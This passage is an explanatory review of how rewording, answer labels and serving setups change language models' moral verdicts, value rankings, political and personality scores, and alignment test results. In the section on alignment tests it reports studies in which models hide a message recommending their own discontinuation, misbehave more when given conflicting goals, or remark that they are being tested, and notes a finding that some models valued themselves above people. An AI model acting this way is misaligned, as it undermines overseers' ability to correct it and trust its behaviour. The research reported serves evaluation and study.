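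A yes-or-no question is also a multiple-choice question with two options, and "yes" usually comes first. Huang repeated both the original and reversed questions from the pairs above with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no" in the answer instruction. For Haiku 4.5, this cut the excess of double "no" answers from 94 points to 22, so much of its apparent preference for "no" was a preference for whichever answer came last. For Sonnet 4.5, the excess fell only from 94 to 79, and for Luna it hardly changed.

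### Why reversing the question cannot find the cause

A model that answers "yes" to the question "Do you approve of this plan? Answer only with yes or no." gives an affirmative verdict, uses the word "yes" and picks the first of the two answers. Changing "approve" to "oppose" reverses what "yes" implies about the plan, but a "yes" still combines the affirmative verdict, the word and the first position. If the model answers "no" to both questions, something other than the plan is affecting its answers, but the tester can't tell what it is.

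The remedy depends on the cause. Alternating the order of the answers cancels a preference for a position, while a preference for a word requires different labels. Neither remedy removes the effect if the model favours the affirmative verdict itself.

### Separating the causes

Huang took 20 dilemmas from material used by Cheung and colleagues, 19 of them word for word. In each, one option breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit and the other keeps the rule. Huang first used a flip pair, two forms of one question that differ in a single feature of how the answer is given, in this case whether the verb is "approve" or "oppose".

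Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses breaking the rule when this takes a "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and *p*₋ the probability that it endorses breaking the rule when this takes a "no" ("Do you oppose?"). If the form of the question has no effect, the two are equal. The model's stance *z* and the pull of the form *b* are

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1,

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

Stance runs from −1 for a model that always keeps the rule to +1 for one that always breaks it. The pull runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes". Suppose *p*₊ is 0.9 and *p*₋ is 0.3. The model then answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it approves and 70% of the time when asked whether it opposes. Its stance is 0.2, a slight preference for breaking the rule, and its pull towards "yes" is 0.6. A tester would have reported 90% support after asking only the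 "approve" question, but 30% after asking only the "oppose" question.

The second step separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position by measuring *b* with "yes or no" and again with "no or yes". A pull towards the word "no" lowers *b* in both orders. A pull towards the last answer lowers *b* when "no" comes last and raises it when "yes" does. The pull of the word is therefore half the sum of the two values, and the pull of position is half their difference. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, *b* was −0.91 with "yes" first, and the published components imply about −0.48 with "no" first. This gives −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for position, so the model favoured both "no" and whichever answer came last. Huang calls the −0.91 measured in the usual order the apparent bias, because a tester who only reversed the question would have found it.

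In this design, "yes" still always expresses the affirmative verdict, so the third step replaces the words with neutral labels, as in "A for yes or B for no". Each question has eight versions, which combine the two verbs, the two meanings of "A" and the two orders of the answers. Across these versions, the affirmative verdict is paired with each letter, appears in each position and supports each course equally often, so the effects of letter, position and stance cancel out in the average. If the model still gives more affirmative than negative verdicts, the difference between their shares is its verdict attachment.

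### Two models with opposite problems

Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in the amount of reasoning requested. Each trial was a new conversation with a single question, at temperature 1. The main results leave out two dilemmas about a vet because several models refused to answer them. The table shows three models without reasoning. Negative values mean a pull towards "no" in the first two columns of results and towards the last answer in the third.

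| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 (−0.08 to +0.16) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 (−0.04 to +0.11) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 (+0.27 to +0.57) |

With the answers in the usual order, Sonnet 4.5 said "no" about 95% of the time, whether the verb was "approve" or "oppose". When letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", almost none of this tendency remained as an attachment to the verdict itself, so the bias came from the word "no" and its position.

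Luna would pass an ordinary balanced audit, which reverses the verb and alternates the answer order, because every pull in that test is close to zero. Yet when letters stood for the answers, 71% of its verdicts were affirmative, and it often affirmed both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. The attachment was almost as strong with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39) as with letters. Claude Sonnet 5 had an attachment of +0.26 with letters.

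It is unclear why Luna's attachment does not appear when it answers "yes" or "no". It seems doubtful that the pull of the word "no" simply cancels it. If the pulls added up, that pull would need to be about 0.45, but in tests with other answer words, Luna's word preferences ran in the opposite direction to those of the Claude models. The attachment may depend on a letter or symbol standing for the verdict.

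Claude Opus 5 without reasoning also favoured the letter "B", picking it about 66% of the time even though "B" meant "yes" and "no" equally often. With 1 and 2 as labels, it had almost no preference. The kind of letter preference found in Llama 2 therefore still exists in a much newer model.

The intervals call for some caution because Huang calculated them by resampling dilemmas, and no main comparison had more than 18. Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment comes from only 11, because many of its responses did not follow the required format. In a simulation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. They are also not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Of 276 estimates, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, while chance alone would produce about 14. Some kind of bias is therefore well established. These problems can't explain an attachment as large as Luna's,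 but they could explain many of the smaller estimates.

### Are "approve" and "oppose" opposites?

The evidence is against reading Sonnet 4.5's "no" answers as partly a sign of neutrality. A person with no view on a plan could honestly answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of it and when asked whether they oppose it. But a neutral model should also give two negative verdicts when "B" stands for "no", and Sonnet 4.5 did not favour negative verdicts when it answered with letters. The models also nearly always chose a course of action when they could answer in their own words. Neutrality does not explain Luna's results either, because Luna favoured the affirmative verdict, though someone with mixed feelings might both approve of a plan and oppose it.

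To see how much the results depended on the verbs, Huang reran the test on the three models in the table with fully reworded questions. In each pair, one question asked about breaking the rule and the other about keeping it, and neither used negation. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13 (interval −0.03 to +0.28), and its apparent bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35. An audit with these questions would have revealed the bias, so Luna passes only when the tester swaps the verb. Haiku 4.5's apparent bias also grew, from −0.74 to −0.94, and Sonnet 4.5's grew slightly, to −0.96.

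These changes are much larger than the variation from repeating the same prompt. When Huang repeated identical prompts 3 to 14 days later, Luna's answers matched only 86% of the time, but the differences nearly cancelled out and its average stance moved by only 0.001. Verdict attachment therefore seems to depend on both the model and how the question is asked, so a single correction factor for each model would not work.

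### Small biases on easy dilemmas

A model that strongly favours one course will choose it in either form of the question, so its bias will not show. To allow for this, Huang measured each model's stance without asking it to choose between two answers. The models rated how acceptable each course was on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The request had 24 versions, which also varied the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and which end of the scale was good. The stance rating *θ* is the average difference between the two courses' ratings, scaled to run from −1 to +1.

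These ratings were fairly stable. Depending on the model, rewording the request typically moved them by 0.10 to 0.21, while the pull in yes-or-no questions reached 0.9. Huang then fitted the yes-or-no answers to the curve

*p*± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)).

Here *m* is the model's susceptibility, or how far the form of the question shifts its effective stance. When *s* is small, the model is decisive, so even a slight preference produces nearly the same answer every time.

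For the pull of the word in Haiku 4.5, *m* was −0.416 and *s* was 0.375. If the model rates the two courses equally (*θ* = 0), the formula gives a 25% chance of endorsing the rule-breaking course when that requires answering "yes" and a 75% chance when it requires answering "no", a pull of −0.50. If *θ* is 0.9, the chances are 78% and 97%, and the pull is only −0.19. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a tester who happened to choose dilemmas where the model strongly favoured one course would find much less bias.

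GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both had almost no average bias, but the wording had more room to affect GPT-5.4 mini. It was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its estimated susceptibility to the answer words was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its low average is little evidence of how it would handle harder choices. GPT-5.4 mini still showed some bias, as its verdict attachment with letters was +0.22.

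Huang also used the curve to predict Haiku 4.5's behaviour on ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before looking at any of the model's yes-or-no answers. The predicted pulls were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, against observed values of −0.49 and −0.32. These predictions were close, but for position, the average pull from the original dilemmas, −0.33, would have been more accurate. The method predicted the pull on individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. It is better at explaining how easy dilemmas can hide bias than at predicting a model's answer to a new dilemma.

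### What reasoning changes

Letting the models reason before answering reduced the largest biases. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved 0.70 towards zero, and the apparent biases of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 moved about 0.3. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5 also lost almost all of their preference for the letter "B".

But reasoning did not reduce every kind of bias. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but it still preferred the word "no". Huang collected the data for that setting about two weeks later than the rest, so changes in the service could explain some of the difference. Luna's apparent bias hardly moved as reasoning increased (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. A tester who only reversed the question would have concluded that reasoning made no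 difference. GPT-5.4 mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

The requested setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls. When Huang gave it a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. Comparing such settings can make reasoning appear to have no effect when the model has barely reasoned, so testers need to report how many reasoning tokens it used.

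### Letting the model answer in its own words

The most direct way to avoid these effects is to remove the answer words and labels from the task. Huang asked models to state the one course of action they would take, in their own words, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two model judges, one Claude and one GPT, then classified each response as favouring the rule-breaking course, favouring the other or making no clear choice.

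This produced 23,035 responses from 21 of the 23 configurations. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of all responses, and they always agreed on what it was. Changing the order or names of the categories in the judges' instructions never reversed a clear choice. Huang also classified 120 difficult responses without seeing the judges' decisions, and agreed with the Claude judge on 88% of them and with the GPT judge on 78%. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether the model had made a clear choice, and only one was about which course it had chosen.

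The stances in these responses closely followed the numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across the dilemmas. They followed *z*, the stance from the yes-or-no questions after removing the effect of the question's form, equally well. So the models rank the dilemmas fairly consistently, even when a single yes-or-no question misrepresents that ranking. Despite the high correlation, a model could still endorse a larger share of actions in one format than in another, if that format made it more permissive on every dilemma.

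These findings all concern familiar dilemmas with fixed stories, which the models may have seen during training. In ordinary use, people tell the story in their own way and often ask follow-up questions. Free-text answers avoid the bias toward "yes" or "A", but the way the story is told and the instructions can still change the verdict.

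## Moral judgements and alignment scores under rewording

To call a model honest, or to say that it values human life above property, is to predict how it will behave in untested situations. A correct answer to a physics question is still correct if the model gives it under only one wording, but if a model favours the young over the old only when the options have certain labels, there is little reason to think that it favours the young at all. Many moral questions also have no agreed answer, so consistency is one of the few things a tester can check.

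### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Google DeepMind researchers and academic co-authors argued in *Nature* that existing tests cannot show whether a model understands moral problems. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university of co-author and philosopher Joshua May, they distinguish moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has memorised the usual answers to famous dilemmas can perform well without being competent. Competence is better evidence than performance that a model will also behave well in new cases, such as deciding who receives a donated organ.

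*Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes research in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. It also describes a proposal to test models on new scenarios, each in many versions that vary both relevant and irrelevant features. For example, a competent model should judge that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, and its verdict should not change with the day of the week. A harder case resembles incest on the surface but has different ethical implications, so a model that rejects it simply as incest is probably matching patterns.

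May does not believe that current systems are morally competent. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and recommends giving moral problems to the best models, with reasoning enabled, to see this. But a good conversation is evidence of performance, and testing competence would require repeating it with the irrelevant details changed. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also warn that existing evaluations may not adequately assess moral reasoning.

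### Preferences created by labels

In the driving dilemmas, the *Nature* paper's example of a changed label, new labels almost entirely reversed Llama 2's apparent preferences. A model that nearly always picks "(B)" should show no moral preferences, because its choice does not depend on who would die. Oh and Demberg traced the apparent preferences to the dilemma-generating software, which they had taken from a 2024 study by Takemoto. In about three quarters of the dilemmas about group size, choosing the first option counted as favouring the larger group. The dilemmas about age, fitness and gender had the same imbalance. A model that always chose the first option would therefore seem to favour large groups, the old, the fit and men, and always choosing the second would reverse these apparent preferences.

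Oh and Demberg then counterbalanced the dilemmas and tried 16 forms of the prompt. Some changed only a separator or turned "Respond with one word only" into a question. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer under all 16 forms in 12.6% of dilemmas, and three smaller models did so in at most 1.3%. These figures include sampling noise, which they did not report separately. One form asked which outcome was better "for you" rather than for autonomous driving, which is arguably a different question.

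Llama 3.1 70B's consistency depended heavily on which feature distinguished the two groups in a dilemma. Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas for each of six features, so that the groups differed mainly in that feature. They then counted how often the model's answers to three forms of the prompt were not all the same, which would happen 75% of the time if it answered at random. Averaged over seven changes to the prompt, the answers were inconsistent 70% of the time for gender and 59% for age and fitness, but only 22% for the number of lives and 16% for people versus pets. Under most forms of the prompt, the model therefore had a fairly stable preference for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but almost no stable preference between men and women. The main exception was a form that listed the second label before the first. With that change, the answers were inconsistent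 54% of the time for people versus pets and 73% for the number of lives.

The larger model could also follow the task. When one option killed people and the other spared them, it chose to spare them 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Llama 2 7B did so 90% of the time with "Case" labels but 51% with letters, which is close to chance.

### Everyday conflicts told in different ways

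For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. A verdict can blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Two reviewers checked 100 of these versions and judged that all preserved the core conflict. Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared with each model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post.

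| Model | Three runs of the original not all the same | Estimated disagreement between two runs | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change of narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

Surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider this to be within the models' noise floors of 4% to 13%. But those noise floors count any disagreement among three runs. If one run differs from the other two, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two runs of the same prompt disagree only about two thirds as often as the noise floor indicates. By this estimate, surface edits affected GPT-4.1 and probably Claude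 3.7 Sonnet, but not DeepSeek V3. Some of those flips may be justified, because removing a sentence can remove a relevant fact.

Changing the narration flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise can explain. In about 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped after this change. Of all flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was blamed, which would have mattered to the person asking.

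The 24.3% figure averages two kinds of rewrite. One retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other flipped 21.3%. It kept the first person but removed the forum's own language, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Since the third-person version also dropped the forum's language, much of its effect may be unrelated to who tells the story.

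Removing the forum's language is probably a substantive change. A model has probably seen many such posts in training, together with the replies, and may take "AITA" as a request to predict what the forum would decide. "Am I at fault?" does not suggest the forum's standard. The paper also describes instructions tailored to each format, so the answer labels may have changed along with the story.

The case for treating the narrator as incidental is stronger, although a careful listener may trust a first-person account less, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a retelling can change how intentional an act seems. The third-person rewrites produced fewer verdicts that blamed either side alone and more that blamed everyone or no one. If distrust of the narrator explained the flips, the rewrites should mostly have moved blame away from the narrator. A cleaner test would compare first-person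 and third-person versions of the same story, both without the forum's language and with the same instructions.

Other versions added remarks that might reasonably count as evidence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". In one dilemma, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question. Across all the dilemmas, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, so the models were not simply agreeing with the user.

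### The same story with different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions for 1,200 of the stories. The original format asked for a verdict and then an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered stories, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. The move to the system prompt flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The third alternative gave the model only the story, and another model inferred a verdict from the free-form reply. All three alternative formats led to the same verdict in 35.7% of cases.

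That last figure overstates the effect of incidental changes, because a story with no instructions includes no request for a verdict. About a fifth of the free-form replies to unaltered stories contained no verdict. The replies were also hard to classify, and two people who classified 100 of them agreed on only 66%. The three formats that included a request for a verdict all produced the same verdict for about 65% of the unaltered stories.

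The 1,200 stories were also harder than usual because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers for each of the four main verdicts. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The flip rates for instructions are therefore higher than they would be for ordinary posts and are not directly comparable with the 24.3% for narration.

The share of verdicts that held the narrator solely at fault fell from 38.2% in the original format to 9.2% in the free-form format, a drop too large to be explained by sorting errors. When the models received only the story, they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. A researcher who relied on the forced verdicts would therefore expect chatbots to give users much more blame than they do.

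Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude with extended thinking, still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts overall. In dilemmas where the models rechecked their conclusions under every format, verdicts agreed across formats 38% of the time, compared with 76% where they never rechecked. Difficult dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement.

### Ranking moral values

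If a model weighs moral values against one another, its choices should fit a ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tested this on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. Each prompt described two wrongs, such as a physical injury and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Seven moral principles form 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six sets of these pairs with different levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the answers "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers.

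Choices cannot fit a single ranking if they form a cycle, such as A is worse than B, B is worse than C and C is worse than A. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable choice in every pair. Coin tosses would achieve this in only about one set in 400. But only eight sets fit a ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

A model could also pass the basic test by always choosing the first option, if the principles always appeared in the same sequence. Reversing the order checks for this, and it changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of the 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with three of its six sets unchanged. The criterion is strict, because a single close pair can alter a ranking of seven principles, but some changes were much larger. In one of Grok's sets, causing physical harm fell from the most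 serious wrong to the second least serious.

Averaging hid most of this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact. That seems too harsh for averaging over both orders, since counterbalancing is meant to cancel the effect of position. But averaging over stories of different severity can produce a ranking that describes none of them, and such a ranking is a poor guide to the model's judgement of a particular case.

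*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reported that most evaluations of moral preferences used a single phrasing, and that sampling several phrasings revealed inconsistencies.

### Tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Alignment tests measure behaviour such as lying, manipulation or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers have studied the effect of wording on these tests much less than on tests of ability. In 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, spent five days studying this effect. They took a few prompts from tests of honesty and persuasion, wrote their own for sycophancy, and had GPT-4o-mini vary them in 26 ways, including typos, new formatting, and changes of sentiment and framing. Model judges scored the responses of 14 models, including some frontier models.

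Effects that appeared for one model or test usually did not appear for others. More capable models were not clearly more consistent, and deeper changes to the prompt did not clearly have larger effects than superficial ones. On the sycophancy test, however, almost all the models' scores changed more between variations of the prompt than between repeats of the original, so wording probably had some effect there.

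The project collected so little data that it could only have detected very large effects. It used two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation four times, so the honesty test has only eight responses per model for each variation. If a model is honest half the time, the standard error of its measured honesty rate is about 18 percentage points, so even a change of 30 points would be weak evidence.

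One steady effect was that framing a prompt hypothetically made the models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. The participants acknowledge picking this result out of many. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 comparisons would appear significant by chance. A hypothetical frame may also be more than an incidental change, because it suggests that nobody will act on the answer.

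*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with 628,653 samples from 23 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers, who worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, placed the models in 11 simulated workplaces where they had an opportunity to do something people would disapprove of. For example, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently, so they could compare apparently incidental changes with relevant ones.

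The names of the tags around the model's written reasoning had very little effect. The clearest exception was a tag name that is common in published alignment tests, which had a small effect on the most capable models, perhaps because it suggested that they were being tested. Adding irrelevant material to the workplace increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, while Google's hardly changed and OpenAI's gave mixed results. Averaging over all the models would have hidden much of this variation.

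Relevant changes had more consistent effects. Giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goals and people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. This suggests that the models' behaviour depended on more than surface features. But Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until misbehaviour appeared, and the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they were being tested, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

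### Political opinions

Many studies give models political questionnaires and treat the scores as the models' opinions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked every question in three wordings. Each model reversed its position on at least one topic, and Mistral did so on 11, though reversals were fairly rare overall. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on real parliamentary motions. Rewording the request changed some of the smaller models' votes but very few of those cast by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The models' overall ideological positions stayed the same under every wording.

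Rewording a questionnaire can change the conclusion drawn from a model's answers even when the individual answers stay similar. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social scale. It compared scores in different languages, first with the official wording and then with a paraphrase made by translating the text into German and back. For Mistral Large, the average answers to each statement correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between the two versions. But only one of five models scored reliably lower on the economic scale in Spanish than in English with the official wording, and four did with the paraphrase. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points higher in Spanish with the official wording, and this difference disappeared with the paraphrase. Differences between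 languages are small compared with the range of opinions, so minor changes in wording can create or remove them.

The apparent size of an effect also depends on what agreement is compared with. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how strongly they would support various tweets, on a scale from 1 to 5. It then reworded the question and reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong support. After allowing for the reversal, 71% of the ratings were within one point of the original, compared with 52% expected if both ratings were chosen at random. The average difference was 1.05 points, compared with 1.6 for random ratings. For news items, 80% of the ratings were within one point.

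Earlier work found similar effects. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues in which larger models handled changes in wording better but still had trouble with negation and opposites. It also reports that Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) found that responses to World Values Survey questions were sensitive to wording and answer order. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses seven prompts for each politician's post to avoid relying on a single form. Five are direct questions about matters such as agreement and support, and two are requests to reply to the post or comment on it. The prompts are related but not exactly equivalent, since a person can agree with a statement without supporting the politician who made it.

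### Personality scores

Researchers also give models personality questionnaires written for people, most often those for the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. *FATE-5* (2026) notes that the scores can vary with the wording and the response format, and that models may have seen the questions in training. It recommends using several questionnaires and formats. *CAPE* (2025) describes a broader test that varies the temperature, the instructions, the wording of the items, and the wording and order of the options. The test also keeps earlier answers in the conversation, because a chatbot's personality in real use may depend on what it has already said.

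*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that such questionnaires misrepresent how models behave. Its tests present the answer options in both orders, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all" and the reverse. A model that favours the first option would otherwise appear to have whichever traits the questionnaire describes.

Another approach measures traits from a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for three small models with ten sets of reworded prompts. The scores varied less than those from two questionnaires and from open-ended questions, but this is an advantage only if they also predict behaviour.

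### The case for stable values

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models do have values in a meaningful sense. They had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and fitted the choices with a statistical model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a reply that uses the same kind of model, explains that each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*ₓ and a noise level *σ*ₓ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

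P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities differ by 1 and both noise levels are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time.

If wording or chance determined most choices, no single set of utilities would fit them well. Mazeika and colleagues found that independently sampled choices were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, from the organisation behind the research, presents this as a challenge to the view that outputs merely reflect biases in the training data. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another, and reported that some models valued themselves above people.

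A good fit shows that a model's choices are coherent under the template that produced them, but the model could be equally coherent under another template and have different utilities. One critic tested this by repeating an experiment in which GPT-4o seemed to value one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. In the original experiment, the model had to choose which of two "implied" states of the world it preferred, and the prompt didn't specify what happened to anyone not mentioned. When the critic stated who would be saved and who would die, the ratio fell to 1.4.

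Mazeika replied that the two prompts imply different situations, so their utilities need not match exactly. The same defence has been made for the disease problem, where "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200". The defence is reasonable, but it undermines the exchange rates, because a ratio that depends on guesses about people the prompt does not mention does not measure what a life is worth to the model. Mazeika also agreed that models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

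Two later studies show limits on what such utilities can predict. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that the context in which a model was deployed changed its ranking of countries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. It gave each model pairs of identical tasks, with success leading to a highly ranked outcome in one and a low-ranked outcome in the other. Model judges that were not told which was which found that the work was no better for the preferred outcome. A ranking therefore cannot be assumed to influence a model's other behaviour. The preferences may still be real, since a model may do its best whatever the reward, as most users would want.

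Some results were more stable. Llama 3.1 70B fairly consistently chose to save people over pets under most forms of the prompt, though not when the labels appeared in reverse order. The ideological positions in the parliamentary study remained stable when the prompts were reworded. Among newer models, Li and colleagues detected no reliable shift when they paraphrased the ProtectionBench prompts, and the free-text choices in Huang's dilemmas closely followed the models' numerical ratings.

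Under the formula in *Utility Engineering*, rewording a prompt can reverse a close decision while barely affecting a strong preference. Suppose both noise levels are 1 and a new wording reduces the difference in utility by 0.3. If the difference was 3, the probability of choosing the better outcome falls only from 98% to 97%. If it was 0.1, the probability falls from 53% to 44%, and a model that always gives its most likely answer reverses its choice. The rewording can also distort an exchange rate, which depends on the exact size of the differences.

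*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes the middle position that a model has a latent core of values but expresses them in a range of answers, shaped by context and reasoning. Context could then explain away any inconsistency, but Kunievsky and Evans' division of variation into intent, wording and chance offers a way to test the idea. If the core exists, most of the variation in a model's choices should come from the outcomes at stake, and little from how the question describes them.

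## The same model served differently or placed in a different scaffold

A model's answers to the same prompt can depend on its serving stack, which is the hardware, numerical precision and software used to run its weights. Changing the serving stack is a clear case of an incidental change, because the model still receives exactly the same text about the same situation.

### Why the order of addition matters

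Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. A computer that works out (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored digits of 10²⁰. If it works out 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) instead, it gets 0.1.

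Language models usually run at low precision, where the same thing happens with ordinary numbers. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043. This is more than half the distance from 1 to the next number, so adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. But adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and so does adding 0.0027 to that. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

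### How other users' requests change an answer

A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, because this is much faster than processing them one at a time. Running a model involves adding up very long lists of numbers, so the server's chips split each list into blocks, add up each block and then combine the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests in the batch affects the size and order of these blocks. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the service.

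Thinking Machines Lab reported in September 2025 that a typical pass through a model usually contains no additions whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Many engineers had blamed such additions for the varying outputs, because GPUs, the chips that run most models, do many calculations in parallel. Multiplying the same matrices twice gives exactly the same result, so the server's calculation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same. No single user controls the rest of the batch, though, and servers that use other kinds of chips have the same problem.

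Thinking Machines ran the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). All the answers were identical after Thinking Machines replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones. These add up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Random sampling cannot explain the 80 answers, because changing the kernels would not have removed it.

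Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot always use the fastest way of splitting up the work. The *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discussion on OpenAI's forum mentions a test that took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with the new ones, an increase of 62%. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that these kernels slow down every request, including the many that don't need repeatable answers. A service could instead stop combining requests into batches of varying size, but they report that this slows it down severely.

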